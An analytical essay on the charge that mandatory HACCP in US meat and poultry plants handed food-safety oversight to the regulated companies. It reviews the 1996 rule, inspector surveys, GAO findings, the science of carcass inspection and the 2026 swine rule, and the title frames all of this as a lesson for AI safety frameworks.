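# The charge that mandatory HACCP handed food safety oversight to the regulated companies, and what it implies for AI safety frameworks

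## What HACCP changed in food inspection, and what critics said it did

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP, is a method in which a food company identifies the steps where its product could become dangerous, sets controls at those steps, monitors them and keeps records. It became compulsory in American meat and poultry plants between 1998 and 2000. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agency that inspects meat and poultry, kept its inspectors in the plants but gave many of them the different job of checking that the company's own safety system worked. Inspectors' unions and consumer groups objected that the government was handing oversight to the companies it was meant to oversee.

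The dispute matters for AI because some recent laws give legal force to safety frameworks, the documents in which an AI developer says which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Whether the food record is a warning for those laws depends first on what HACCP changed, which was less than its critics sometimes implied in some ways and more in others.

### The slaughter line under traditional inspection

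The Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906 and the Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 require government inspectors to examine the carcass of every animal that a plant slaughters for food. This is called carcass-by-carcass inspection. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman*, Circuit Judge Randolph (2000) described the method, which had not changed for decades. Inspectors stand at fixed points while the line moves past them. They use sight, touch and smell (known in the trade as organoleptic inspection) to check the head, internal organs and outside of each carcass for tumours, inflammation, parasites and other disease. A carcass with no such signs gets the USDA mark and can be sold. On a red-meat line, a doubtful carcass goes to a veterinarian, and anything unfit to eat is condemned.

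Government oversight covered much more than the carcass. According to FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), the rule that made HACCP mandatory, the agency had to approve a plant's blueprints and equipment before use, and its regulations set exact cooking times and temperatures for many products. Inspectors checked every slaughter plant for cleanliness each morning before work could start.

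None of this could detect bacteria such as *Salmonella* and the dangerous strain *E. coli* O157:H7, which leave no sign that an inspector can see or smell. FSIS estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year. An outbreak in 1993 forced regulators to address the problem. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain infected 623 people in the northwestern states with *E. coli* O157:H7, and four children died.

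### The seven principles, and a plan for a poultry chiller

NASA scientists had pioneered HACCP to keep astronauts' food safe, and some food companies had used it since the early 1970s. The National Academy of Sciences and the Government Accountability Office (GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress) had urged USDA to adopt a similar system. A federal advisory committee on food microbiology reduced the method to seven principles in 1992, and GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (1999) found that USDA's regulations followed them with little or no deviation.

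The table pairs each principle with an entry from an invented plan for a poultry chiller, the tank of cold water that cools birds after slaughter. The temperatures and intervals are only illustrations.

| Principle | Entry in the chiller plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Analyse the hazards reasonably likely to occur | *Salmonella* multiplies on carcasses that stay warm |
| 2. Identify the critical control points, the steps where a control can prevent or reduce a hazard | The exit of the chiller |
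| 3. Set a critical limit, the measured value that the process must meet at that step | Breast meat at 40°F (4.4°C) or colder |
| 4. Monitor the step | An employee probes ten birds every hour |
| 5. Decide the corrective action in advance | Hold all birds since the last good reading, chill them again or discard them, and repair the fault |
| 6. Keep records | A log of each temperature, with the time and the employee's initials |
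| 7. Verify that the system works | A supervisor calibrates the thermometer, watches a check each shift and reviews the log before shipment |

Suppose the two o'clock reading is 46°F. The employee must log that figure, because FSIS's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (2021), the codified regulation, requires actual values. The plant holds every bird that has left the chiller since one o'clock. It must then find and remove the cause, bring the chiller back under control, take steps to prevent a repeat and make sure that no harmful product reaches the market. Missing the limit does not by itself invalidate the plan, but if the plant fails to take the steps its plan requires in that event, FSIS can find the whole system inadequate.

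The company also has to show that the plan itself is sound, a step called validation. For the chiller, it would need scientific evidence that 40°F controls *Salmonella*, and readings showing that this chiller, run by these employees, reaches 40°F. A senior manager signs the plan. The current regulation, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), requires the company to reassess the plan at least once a year and whenever a change in suppliers, equipment or staff could affect the hazards.

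The company chooses the critical limit, but the limit must comply with existing FSIS regulations and be designed to meet any target the agency has set for the product.

A government inspector can check all this by probing a bird, watching the employee do it, or reading the log at the end of the shift. Each of these counts as verification, the term for government checks that a company's own controls work. Much of the later argument was about how often reading the log replaced the other two checks.

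### What the 1996 rule required

FSIS published the rule on July 25, 1996, after receiving about 7,500 written comments. Large plants, with 500 or more employees, had to have HACCP running by January 1998, small plants by January 1999 and very small plants by January 2000. The Food and Drug Administration had already issued a HACCP rule for seafood processors in December 1995. FSIS borrowed some of that rule's wording, including the test for which hazards a plan must cover.

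The HACCP plan was one of four requirements in the meat and poultry rule. Another was that plants write sanitation procedures and keep daily records showing they had followed them. A plant that did this no longer had to wait for an inspector's approval before starting work in the morning.

The other two involved laboratory tests, and how the rule divided this work matters for the delegation charge. Slaughter plants had to test carcasses for generic *E. coli*, a mostly harmless gut bacterium whose presence indicates faecal contamination. A chicken plant took one sample for every 22,000 birds and judged the latest 13 results together. If the newest result exceeded 1,000 colony-forming units per millilitre of rinse fluid, or if more than three of the 13 exceeded 100, the plant had reason to doubt that its process was still keeping hazards down consistently. FSIS derived the two cut-offs from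 a national survey, in which roughly 80 percent of broiler chickens tested below the lower figure and 98 percent below the higher one.

FSIS called these numbers guidelines. A run of bad *E. coli* results would bring closer inspection, and repeated runs would count as evidence against the plant, but no single failure to meet the guidelines was a violation. A plant did violate the rule if it failed to conduct or record the tests, and it could lose its inspection service as a result.

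FSIS first proposed that companies test for *Salmonella* daily, but under the final rule the government did the testing itself. FSIS staff took samples unannounced and compared each plant's results with a performance standard, which is a limit on test results rather than a rule about procedure. For broilers, the limit was the national average at the time, 20 percent of carcasses testing positive. No such standard had existed for bacteria like *Salmonella* on raw meat and poultry, so in this respect the rule gave the government a new, direct check on safety.

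FSIS also dropped several proposed requirements. Its first draft would have required slaughter plants to treat every carcass with an antimicrobial and livestock plants to chill carcass surfaces to 50°F within five hours and 40°F within 24. Consumer groups wanted to keep these measures. Industry argued that fixed instructions contradicted the idea of a plan designed by the plant, and FSIS largely agreed, although it said it would keep working towards a performance standard for cooling.

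FSIS said it "will not approve or validate HACCP plans" before plants used them, arguing that prior approval would undo the new division of responsibilities. Instead, inspectors would compare each plan with the seven principles when it took effect, and special teams would return later to examine the science. A new plant received only a conditional grant of inspection and had 90 days of commercial production to validate its plan.

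Consumer groups had opposed this arrangement during the rulemaking. According to the Consumer Federation of America, they argued that USDA could know whether plans were comprehensive only if it collected and reviewed them first. Industry representatives replied that companies would take responsibility for having an effective plan, and that the agency should assume a plan was valid. The public would see little of the plans because plants kept them, FSIS would not normally hold copies, and any copies it did hold would often be exempt from disclosure as trade secrets under the freedom of information law.

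The 1996 rule kept government inspectors on the slaughter line. About 2,000 commenters insisted that HACCP must not replace carcass-by-carcass inspection, and FSIS agreed that it could not, because the statutes required such inspection. In 2002 about 3,400 inspectors still worked the slaughter lines, while another 4,100 oversaw HACCP systems. But FSIS also said it would review what the line inspectors did. That review led to a pilot project, begun in the late 1990s, in which company employees took over sorting, the work of removing or trimming defective carcasses. Critics often referred to both changes as HACCP, but a plant can have a HACCP plan while government inspectors still sort every carcass, and most slaughter plants at first operated this way.

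### From a noncompliance record to a closed plant

An inspector who finds a violation, whether faeces on a carcass or an hour missing from a temperature log, describes it in a noncompliance record. The plant's managers reply in writing with what they will do immediately and how they will prevent a repeat, and production usually continues.

If that does not settle the matter, the inspector can act on the spot by holding product, tagging a machine to bar its use, or slowing or stopping the line. The next step is to withhold the mark of inspection, without which the product cannot be sold. Beyond that, FSIS can suspend inspection for one product or for the whole plant, and in the worst cases withdraw it altogether. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) explained that a plant cannot operate while its inspection is suspended. The law lets a plant produce meat for sale only under inspection, so FSIS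 can close it by ceasing to inspect it.

The agency can also place a suspension "in abeyance", which lets the plant keep running while it corrects the problem. Under the rule's separate process for *Salmonella*, a plant had to act after failing one series of government tests, had to reassess its HACCP plan after failing two, and lost inspection after failing three. A later court case, *Supreme Beef*, weakened FSIS's power to enforce its regulations.

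Two features of this enforcement ladder later caused trouble. First, the rule never specified how many noncompliance records, or of what kind, amount to a failed system, a gap GAO pointed out in 1999. Escalation therefore depended on the judgement of inspectors and their supervisors. Second, the ladder included no fines. Many commenters wanted FSIS to back a bill that would have let the Secretary of Agriculture impose civil penalties, but the agency replied that it could run HACCP without new powers. Short of prosecution, which it threatened for falsified records, its serious sanctions all interrupt production or sales, which is a severe response to a long string of small faults.

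### Why USDA wanted companies to carry the responsibility

FSIS's case started from the complaint that the old system had let companies treat the inspector as their quality-control department. Some plants assumed that if the inspector saw no problem, the meat was fit to ship. In extreme cases, FSIS wrote, inspectors had led "bucket brigades" of plant employees through the morning clean-up. The public was paying for work that the companies should have done, and companies had little reason to look for bad carcasses when they could count on inspectors to catch them.

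There was some evidence that a plant's cleanliness depended on its management. Between 1993 and 1995 FSIS sent reviewers unannounced to 1,014 plants. Sanitation problems made up more than 60 percent of the deficiencies they recorded, and fewer than half of the plants accounted for 90 percent of those problems. The agency concluded that the better plants tended to have written sanitation programmes and the chronic offenders did not. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may just be more likely to write things down, but the findings are evidence against the idea that a government inspector on the premises was enough to keep a plant clean.

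Supporters also argued that a plant knows its own process better than a regulator writing one rule for thousands of plants, and that under HACCP it could adopt a new technique without waiting for a rule change. Inspectors who no longer had to direct the cleaning could spend their time on the steps where contamination was most likely. Large parts of the industry agreed, and the American Meat Institute, a trade association, had petitioned FSIS to make HACCP mandatory.

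FSIS and industry disagreed about how to tell whether the plans worked. Industry groups opposed the *Salmonella* tests as contrary to HACCP's emphasis on prevention, and some companies hoped that good process control would earn them less frequent inspection. FSIS held that a plan could not be judged objectively without a performance standard, and that neither was sufficient alone. Many consumer groups tentatively supported HACCP on the condition that the standards would be strict and regularly updated. So the defence of company responsibility, at least in USDA's version, always depended on the government measuring results.

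### Four claims against HACCP

Critics therefore objected less to the method than to what the government would stop doing once companies adopted it. Their objections amount to four claims, which need different kinds of evidence. For example, a court could find the delegation unlawful even if food had become safer, and a lawful system could still be weakly enforced.

The most fundamental criticism is that the government delegated its own work to the companies. In 1998 a group of federal inspectors, their union (the American Federation of Government Employees) and the Community Nutrition Institute, an advocacy group, made this claim in a lawsuit against the pilot project. They asked the court to require that a government inspector inspect each carcass. The claim is easy to apply to sorting, since company employees would do a task that federal employees had done. It is harder to apply to the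 HACCP plans, because nobody in government had been writing hazard analyses for poultry chillers before 1996, so the rule gave companies a new duty more than an old government one.

Critics also claimed that paperwork replaced observation. In comments on the 1996 rule, which FSIS summarized without naming the commenters, some feared that inspectors would rely on records alone, and opponents of the sanitation requirement called it a paperwork exercise. Others pointed out that a plant could falsify its records and that employees who reported it would have no legal protection. FSIS answered that inspectors would still observe conditions directly and could detect falsification, and that the inspection statutes gave it no power to protect whistleblowers in private companies. But in the same document it said it expected inspectors in most plants to rely increasingly on daily sanitation records,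 a shift in the direction the critics feared.

The charge that violations went unpunished concerns how FSIS used its powers, and it came mainly from GAO, which had recommended HACCP. GAO reported in 2002 that FSIS was not ensuring that plants took prompt and effective action after a violation, and that its inspectors did not consistently identify repeat violations. USDA accepted the report's recommendations but thought the report gave it too little credit for work already under way. Some commenters had wanted a much stricter regime from the start, in which failure to meet any HACCP requirement would halt the plant's operations.

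The last claim, that food became less safe, matters most to consumers, but its strong form is the hardest to attribute to a named critic. Many commenters in 1995 predicted fewer inspectors and worse inspection. The Consumer Federation of America, looking back after nearly two decades, made a milder case. It accepted that HACCP had probably played some part in the fall in several foodborne infections between 1996 and 2001, but complained that there had been little progress since. It also listed other changes in the same years, including egg-safety programmes, new ways of reducing contamination and consumer education, any of which could have affected illness rates independently of HACCP.

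## What inspectors and consumer groups reported

Two advocacy groups collected much of the early evidence for the charge from government inspectors. The Government Accountability Project, not to be confused with GAO, is a private group that defends whistleblowers. Public Citizen is a consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. The groups' joint report, *Is America's Meat Fit to Eat?* (Nestor and Hauter, 2000), records what 451 inspectors told them about working under HACCP. It is better known as *The Jungle 2000*, after Upton Sinclair's 1906 slaughterhouse novel, which led Congress to require meat inspection.

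### The Jungle 2000

The Government Accountability Project based its questionnaire on complaints it had already received, and some inspectors commented on the draft. The questionnaire had 114 questions and was 14 pages long. In late June 1999 the group sent it to the regional presidents of the inspectors' union, the National Joint Council of Food Inspection Locals, who passed it on with their own appeals and reminders. In their letters, some of the presidents urged inspectors to reply in order to show how important their jobs were.

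About 2,340 of the roughly 3,850 inspectors trained in HACCP received the survey, and 550 returned it. Nestor and Hauter discarded 99 replies from people who had no HACCP training or did not work in a HACCP plant. Response rates varied widely by region, with 39 usable replies from 57 questionnaires in the Southwest and 16 from 450 in the Mid-Atlantic. The instructions let busy inspectors answer only on the issues that concerned them most, so the number of replies behind each percentage differs, and inspectors with a grievance about an issue were probably more likely to answer questions on it.

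Of those who answered, 81 percent said they could not enforce the law as well as before HACCP. Food safety had become worse according to 61 percent and had improved according to 8 percent. At some point, 79 percent had suspected falsification of company records that they could not address under the policy at the time. Inspectors reported spending five times as long on company records as under the old system, and a third as long inspecting the product. Yet 82 percent favoured HACCP as an addition to continuous government inspection. Only 8 percent would have accepted it as a substitute, but 78 percent thought it had mostly become one.

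Some 64 percent of the inspectors who answered said they had let contamination pass that they would have acted against under the old system. More of them mentioned oil or grease than faeces. Half said they had been ordered to check further down the line whether the company caught a problem, instead of having it removed where they first saw it. Inspectors knew this policy as "let the system work".

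The policy has some logic, because an inspector who steps in before the company's own step for removing faeces never finds out whether that step works. But the test depends on finding the same piece of meat again, and two-thirds of those who answered said they had no time to do so. In one large plant, an inspector who suspected that contaminated meat had got through had to guess which of more than 40,000 sealed boxes in a warehouse to check. Company records were not much help either. Of 379 inspectors who answered a question about contamination they had seen themselves, 144 said the company's records mentioned it less than a quarter of the time or never, and only 32 said the records always did.

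Nestor and Hauter did not claim that their respondents were representative, and they accepted that some may have replied because they disliked HACCP. They argued that the raw counts mattered anyway, since many of these events should almost never happen. This is a good argument for the orders not to intervene. Even if nobody who failed to reply had ever received such an order, the 197 inspectors who reported one would be about 8 percent of everyone who got the questionnaire. The argument does not work for opinions, so the 81 percent who felt less able to enforce the law cannot be taken to represent all inspectors. The report was also careless in places, such as where it gives 125 out of 302 as 33 percent instead of 41 percent.

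### What inspectors in the pilot plants told GAO

A second survey, reported in GAO's *Food Safety* (2001), gave a much more favourable picture, but of a different change. GAO sent a questionnaire to the inspectors and veterinarians in the pilot project on company sorting. It guaranteed anonymity because people who tested the draft found the questions highly sensitive. Union and USDA officials commented on the questionnaire, USDA gave respondents an hour of compensatory time to fill it in, and 93 percent replied.

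| | Nestor and Hauter | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 1999 | 2001 |
| Route to respondents | Through the union | By post, from a USDA list |
| Questionnaires sent | About 2,340 | 225 |
| Usable replies | 451 | 210 |
| Change they were judging | The introduction of HACCP | Company sorting in place of government sorting |
| Safety the same or better | 20% | 71% |
| Safety worse | 61% | 24% |
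| Unsure | 19% | 5% |

The high response rate makes GAO's survey a far better guide to the views of the population it surveyed. But the two results are compatible. HACCP was already compulsory in large plants when the pilot changed who did the sorting, so GAO's respondents were mostly comparing two ways of staffing a line. An inspector could believe both that HACCP had weakened enforcement and that company sorting had made things no worse.

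The 71 percent includes everyone who saw no difference. By 2001, after losing in court, USDA had also put a government inspector back on each pilot line. Asked to compare the two versions of the pilot, 57 percent thought the one with the restored inspector was better for safety, and 27 percent preferred the original. So the survey is weak support for leaving the line entirely to the company.

Sixty-two inspectors in the pilot wrote that their working conditions had improved because they no longer had to repeat the same hand movements all day. Others said they could now oversee the whole line and had more time to examine sample carcasses in detail.

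The respondents also had serious reservations. Asked about line speed and product safety, 59 percent thought the lines ran too fast, 39 percent thought the speed was about right, and nobody thought it too slow. Sixty-seven percent wanted FSIS to develop a standard training curriculum for company staff, and 64 percent wanted a government testing and certification programme. Only 15 percent thought the companies' own training of sorters had helped to a great extent. Thirty respondents worried that FSIS was not properly enforcing its ban on visible faeces, particularly because the restored inspector saw only the back of each carcass. Seven suggested installing a mirror or something similar.

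The advocacy groups used GAO's work selectively. Public Citizen's *Industry-Led Meat Inspection Program Sends Dirty Meat to Market* (2002) presented the GAO report, which also criticised the pilot's design, as confirmation of what the group and the union had said for years. It did not mention that most inspectors in the pilot thought safety was no worse.

### Orders that leave no record

Testimony is most useful for violations that were never recorded. In *The Jungle 2000*, 56 of 281 inspectors said they had been told not to document violations they saw while working on the slaughter line. An auditor counting noncompliance records at their plants would find fewer violations and might conclude that the plants were cleaner. One inspector described a supervisor who barred unscheduled sanitation checks before work started, even when the inspector could see dirty equipment that workers were about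 to use. The inspector asked for a signed, written order, and the supervisor declined.

Inspectors also reported other kinds of pressure that are just as hard to find in written records. Eighty of 432 inspectors said a supervisor had warned them that the company might sue them personally over something they had done on the job. In Public Citizen's *GAO Report Confirms Criticisms of Meat Inspection System* (2002), the union's acting chairman, Paul Johnson, said inspectors had repeatedly asked for training in judging HACCP plans. He said the agency replied that evaluating company plans was not the government's role.

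Company employees had even more reason to keep quiet. About 87 percent of the inspectors who answered said plant workers had secretly asked them for help because they feared their own supervisors. Those fears had some basis. In September 1999 the Supreme Court of Virginia denied job protection to a quality-control inspector whom a poultry company had fired on suspicion of telling government inspectors about contamination. Nestor and Hauter pointed out that federal inspectors had strong legal protection against reprisals, while companies could dismiss their own staff at will. HACCP depends on logs filled in by company employees, who have the least protection if they record a problem.

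It is unclear how common any of this was. Three-quarters of GAO's respondents said noncompliance records had increased under the pilot, and some explained that they had more time and freedom to find and record defects. Under-recording may therefore have depended heavily on how many inspectors a plant had and whether they had to stay on the line.

### Hamburger Hell

In May 2002 the same two groups published *Hamburger Hell*, which relied on USDA's own records of *Salmonella* tests at ground beef plants between January 1998 and October 2001. The objection that the witnesses were unhappy employees therefore applies much less to this report.

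The government tested ground beef in sets of 53 samples, one for each day of production, and a plant failed if more than five were positive. Public Citizen's *Government's Ground Beef Testing Program Leaves Consumers Vulnerable to Dangerous Bacteria* (2002) reported that 77 plants had failed at least one set. USDA waited for all 53 samples before telling a plant to correct anything, even when a sixth positive had already made failure certain. CBS News reported that this took 16 weeks at one Texas plant. Across all the failing plants, the delays added up to nearly 1,000 weeks.

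The groups also objected to a 2001 directive about plants that had failed two sets of tests. If USDA expected such a plant to fail again, it would delay the next set until the plant seemed able to pass. Under the 1996 rule, a plant lost its inspection service after a third failure, so the directive made the heaviest penalty much less likely.

The groups reported that large plants had shipped 218 million pounds of "potentially contaminated" beef during 121 weeks of delay. That figure appears to be an estimate of everything those plants produced in the period. A plant that fails with six positive samples also has 47 in which the laboratory found no *Salmonella*, so much of the meat may have been free of it. The records are good evidence that the government was slow to act on its own test results, but they cannot show how many people became ill because of the delay.

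### Later witnesses, and what each side stood to gain

In early 2015 the Government Accountability Project released affidavits from four inspectors at pork plants in the pilot. Joe Ferguson, who had 23 years' experience, said the number of inspectors on the line had fallen from seven to three while the line ran at 1,300 carcasses an hour (Purdy, 2015, *Whistleblower Report Attacks USDA Pilot at Hormel Plants*). USDA answered that its own November 2014 evaluation had found these plants on a par with others. The other three inspectors withheld their names. One of them, who signed the Government Accountability Project's *Affidavit* (2015), agreed to publication only if the group also removed the plant's name and location, which protects the witness but makes the account very hard for an outsider to check.

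Jill Mauer, an inspector who had worked under both the traditional and newer systems, gave a sworn declaration in 2020 for a lawsuit against USDA's new rules for pork plants. Investigate Midwest's *Faster Lines, Less Federal Oversight and Rising Risks* quotes her as saying that employees had tried to "sneak defective carcasses past me" and that inspectors had about two seconds per pig. Her estimate is plausible, since a line running at 1,300 pigs an hour moves one past every 2.8 seconds. However, Mauer and Ferguson both worked at Quality Pork Processors in Austin, Minnesota, so two of the most quoted witnesses against the newer system describe the same plant.

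Their statements came up again in 2026, when USDA proposed to raise the speed limit for poultry lines and abolish it for many pork lines. Animal Outlook (2026) and dozens of other groups, most of them concerned with animal welfare, cited Mauer and the earlier affidavits in a joint objection to the pork proposal. They also said that company staff trimmed away signs of disease before government inspectors saw the carcass, and that inspectors who tried to stop the line got little support from their superiors. The footnotes for these claims refer only to an "Exhibit B" and don't identify a witness or a plant.

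Amanda Hitt, who has worked with food whistleblowers for 17 years, interviewed two former line inspectors who had concerns about the 2026 plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* (2026). Hitt's own published criticism is about worker injuries. She argued that the study USDA relied on did not reflect daily life at a high-speed plant, which is often short-staffed.

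Almost everyone in this dispute had something to gain. When companies do the sorting, there are fewer government jobs on the line, and the union represents the people who hold them. Faster lines let companies sell more meat from the same plant. In 2017 the National Chicken Council petitioned for higher speeds, and companies and other trade associations supported it in nearly identical letters. One producer complained that speed limits put it at a disadvantage to plants in Canada. FSIS was defending its own policy, and Public Citizen says the agency consistently accused the whistleblowers of only trying to protect their jobs. These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not make any of them false.

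Paula Soldner, who chairs the inspectors' union council, told Investigate Midwest in 2025 that she had seen no glaring food safety problems at the plants she visited under the newer systems, because they had enough staff. But she still thought industry had come to control what inspectors could do.

Christopher Lopez, who inspected at 16 plants between 2023 and 2025, liked looking at the product without having to keep his knives sharp. But he was supposed to watch five company sorters at once. When he flagged a contaminated carcass and did not take control of it immediately, he said, workers would sometimes make the contamination disappear or mix the carcass in with others. An executive at Wayne-Sanderson Farms, a large poultry producer, replied that the company's procedures made hiding defects impossible. Lopez thought the newer system could work well at medium-sized plants, but said the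 large ones "just kind of take advantage of it".

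## What looking at, touching and smelling carcasses can detect

The inspectors and consumer groups who attacked HACCP were defending traditional inspection, which scientists had criticised since at least the 1980s. It detects sick animals, but most illness from meat is caused by bacteria, which often come from animals that looked healthy.

### Diseases that show

Inspectors can see or feel diseases that change an animal's body, such as swine erysipelas, a bacterial infection. FSIS's *PHV Refresher Course Swine* (2025), a training course for the agency's veterinarians, lists fever, swollen joints and raised, diamond-shaped patches on the skin among the signs in live pigs. If a pig has a fever and signs of acute erysipelas, the veterinarian condemns it before slaughter. A pig with milder signs counts as a suspect.

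Until July 2026, someone also had to cut open every slaughtered pig's mandibular lymph nodes, which lie near the jaw, and palpate (feel) the nodes of the gut, liver and lungs. Lymph nodes trap bacteria, and an infected node may swell, harden or fill with pus. Cutting or feeling the nodes can therefore reveal an infection before it has spread far enough to show elsewhere.

These checks also have a purpose beyond preventing illness. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, meat is adulterated if it could injure health, if it is unwholesome, or if someone has concealed damage to it. Few people would knowingly buy a pork chop with an abscess, even if cooking made it harmless, and looking is a sensible way to find abscesses.

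### Bacteria on a healthy-looking carcass

Chickens commonly carry *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* in their guts without becoming ill, and cattle carry *E. coli* O157:H7 in the same way, so a veterinarian who examines these animals finds nothing wrong. During slaughter, the bacteria spread from the gut, feathers or hide to the meat. Each cell is a few thousandths of a millimetre long, and a dose large enough to make someone ill can leave the meat looking and smelling normal.

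To use invented numbers, suppose a gram of gut contents holds a million *Salmonella* cells. A smear weighing one milligram, about as much as a grain or two of sugar, then holds a thousand. A careful inspector might see that smear, but if a spray of water spreads it thinly across the carcass, the colour disappears while some of the cells remain.

Inspectors therefore passed a great deal of contaminated meat. At the time of the 1996 rule, about 20 percent of broilers that had passed government inspection carried *Salmonella*. Two years earlier, GAO had warned that inspectors could not detect microbial contamination by sight, touch or smell. It recommended a risk-based system and cited meat plants that had begun testing for microbes and used the results to find and fix problems.

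Laboratory testing cannot sort carcasses one at a time either. A standard *Salmonella* test takes a day or more, because the bacteria must multiply before the test can detect them, and the bird may have left the plant by then. Testing a sample of birds does not show that the others are free of *Salmonella*, so testing has to be combined with measures that prevent contamination.

Figures from the pilot project on company sorting suggest that visible contamination can fall while *Salmonella* rises. *Review of the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project*, by Hargis, Curtis and colleagues, which FSIS commissioned, compared 11 chicken plants before and after they joined the pilot. The average score for faecal contamination fell almost fivefold and generic *E. coli* also fell markedly, but the share of carcasses with *Salmonella* rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

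The reviewers doubted that the rise was real because sampling had lasted only six weeks at each plant and *Salmonella* varies with the season. FSIS's own tests, which ran longer, found it on 8.2 percent of samples from 21 pilot plants and 8.0 percent from 21 traditional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even if the true rate had not changed, birds that looked much cleaner were no less likely to carry *Salmonella*. Hargis and colleagues thought this was because the bacteria arrive with the flock, and heavily infected flocks produce far more contaminated carcasses.

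### Three reports from the National Academy of Sciences

The best-known statements of the scientific case came from the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. In 1983 the head of FSIS asked the National Research Council, which runs the Academy's studies, to examine the scientific basis of meat and poultry inspection. According to the council's *Poultry Inspection* (1987), FSIS at that point wanted to keep the bird-by-bird inspection required by law, while using new technology and dealing more directly with public health.

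For the first report, published in 1985, FSIS had asked the committee to look specifically at bird-by-bird inspection. The 1987 report covered poultry in more detail. It set out a method of risk assessment and used it to evaluate whether FSIS's techniques were "reasonably related to the level of public health risk". The hazards it considered included chemical residues, which an inspector also cannot see. According to Hargis and colleagues, both reports strongly suggested that USDA move from organoleptic inspection to an approach based on risk and HACCP.

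The 1998 report went further and criticised the law. Its committee considered the compulsory inspection of every carcass an obstacle to safer meat, because it took up time that inspectors could have spent checking how plants controlled bacteria. The committee wanted Congress to rewrite the statutes so that the government could base inspection on scientific assessments of risk. GAO had counted nearly 7 billion birds and livestock a year that federal inspectors had to examine individually, along with 5,900 processing plants that they had to visit at least once every shift.

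This criticism is stronger than the one about eyesight, but it assumes that inspectors taken off the line would then do something more useful. Removing them makes food safer only if they do, and the Academy had no control over whether FSIS would reassign them or just employ fewer inspectors.

### Spreading bacteria by knife and hand

Some of the old procedures may also spread bacteria. Lymph nodes trap bacteria but do not always kill them, and *Salmonella* can survive inside a node that looks normal. A knife that opens the node can carry bacteria to other parts of the carcass or to the next pig, as can hands and gloves. The nodes that inspectors had to feel included those around the gut, which are among the most likely to hold *Salmonella*.

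In *Meat inspection of swine* (2011), the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, listed omitting palpation and cutting among the hygiene measures that would reduce contamination in slaughterhouses. It judged that in routine slaughter the risk of spreading bacteria was greater than the risk of missing the conditions these techniques were meant to find. It still wanted them used on suspect pigs, away from the main line. In June 2014 the EU made visual inspection the normal method for pigs and kept palpation and cutting for cases where the animal's history or appearance suggested a problem.

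The authority's 2012 opinion on poultry was more radical, because European inspectors already examined birds mainly by eye. The authority concluded that looking at carcasses could not detect the most important hazards, chiefly *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella*, and suggested replacing this inspection with limits on bacteria on the carcass and checks on each company's hygiene. This was close to the arrangement USDA had offered in 1996, in which companies ran the process and the government measured the results.

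### The 2026 rule on pigs

On May 21, 2026, the United States followed the European approach to inspecting pigs. FSIS's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026) removed the requirement, effective July 20, to cut into lymph nodes and palpate the viscera (the internal organs). The rule covers both traditional plants, where government inspectors had done this work, and plants under the New Swine Inspection System (NSIS), where company sorters had. Inspectors can still cut or palpate when they see a reason to.

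FSIS argued that condemnations are rare and that the diseases that cause them can be detected in other ways. PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors* (2026), a summary of the rule, gives the overall condemnation rate for 2012 to 2023 as 0.062553 percent, or about one pig in 1,600. FSIS's 2025 proposal said inspectors find arthritis, pyometra (a womb filled with pus) and splenic torsion (a twisted spleen) mainly by looking. FSIS added that visual inspection "may" reduce cross-contamination, a cautious claim about what would be the rule's main health benefit.

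The condemnation rate partly supports FSIS. Inspectors condemned few carcasses for any reason, so cutting and palpation can have led to only a few condemnations. But the rate does not show how often cutting or palpation revealed disease in a pig that otherwise looked healthy, which FSIS would need to know to measure what the two techniques contributed.

When FSIS created the NSIS in 2019, it kept incision and palpation as a way to detect infections such as *Mycobacterium avium*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium. It planned to collect better evidence by letting some plants apply for waivers if they could document that disease was unlikely, and then studying the effect on public health. After reviewing its condemnation data, FSIS decided that it had enough information and did not need the waivers.

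The rule also saves money. FSIS expects NSIS plants to need three to five fewer sorters on each of their 31 lines, saving $7.4 million to $14.7 million. PolicyRisk spreads those savings over ten years, while The Pig Site's *USDA finalizes swine inspection changes expected to cut industry costs* (2026) calls them annual. The Pig Site must be right, since cutting three sorters per line removes 93 sorters, who cost $7.4 million a year at $80,000 each. In 14 traditional plants, FSIS could assign one or two fewer inspectors to the heads and one or two fewer to the viscera, which it estimates would save the agency $2.0 million to $8.4 million a year.

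Even the National Pork Producers Council had doubts about those last figures. In *Proposed Rule Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2025), it agreed that ending the two procedures would not harm food safety, and noted that France, Denmark and the Netherlands do not require them. But it feared that plants would end up with fewer inspectors, and urged FSIS to move any affected inspectors to food safety work away from the line. FSIS calculated its savings from inspectors' salaries, so it seems to expect at least some of those jobs to disappear. The Council also worried about exports, since some foreign buyers may still insist on the old treatment of the lymph nodes.

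Food Safety News' *Post-mortem inspection changes proposed for swine slaughter operations* (2025) published an email exchange in which Thomas Gremillion, director of food policy at the Consumer Federation of America, raised a different concern. He accepted the argument that palpation was a remnant of "poke and sniff" inspection, but asked whether consumers would face a greater risk of illness if FSIS was not replacing it with a modern check. Emilio Esteban, USDA's under secretary for food safety in the Biden administration, welcomed the proposal. He called the requirement obsolete because it was based on disease rates that no longer applied, and said that dropping it would not compromise safety.

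### What the critics can still argue

Denmark's experience is a reason to take Gremillion's question seriously. Records that FSIS (2021) released show that the agency accepted an alternative Danish procedure for inspecting pigs in 2012, after reviewing a risk assessment. The next year Denmark asked to also stop palpating the lungs, the liver and their lymph nodes. Inspectors had palpated these to find granulomatous lymphadenitis, a lumpy inflammation of the nodes often caused by bacteria related to the one that causes tuberculosis. In place of palpation, Denmark would rely partly on visual inspection and partly on government-supervised controls at the farm, which had to be reported when the pigs came to slaughter. The American rule, by contrast, rests mainly on the low condemnation rate and on the claim that disease will be visible elsewhere in the carcass.

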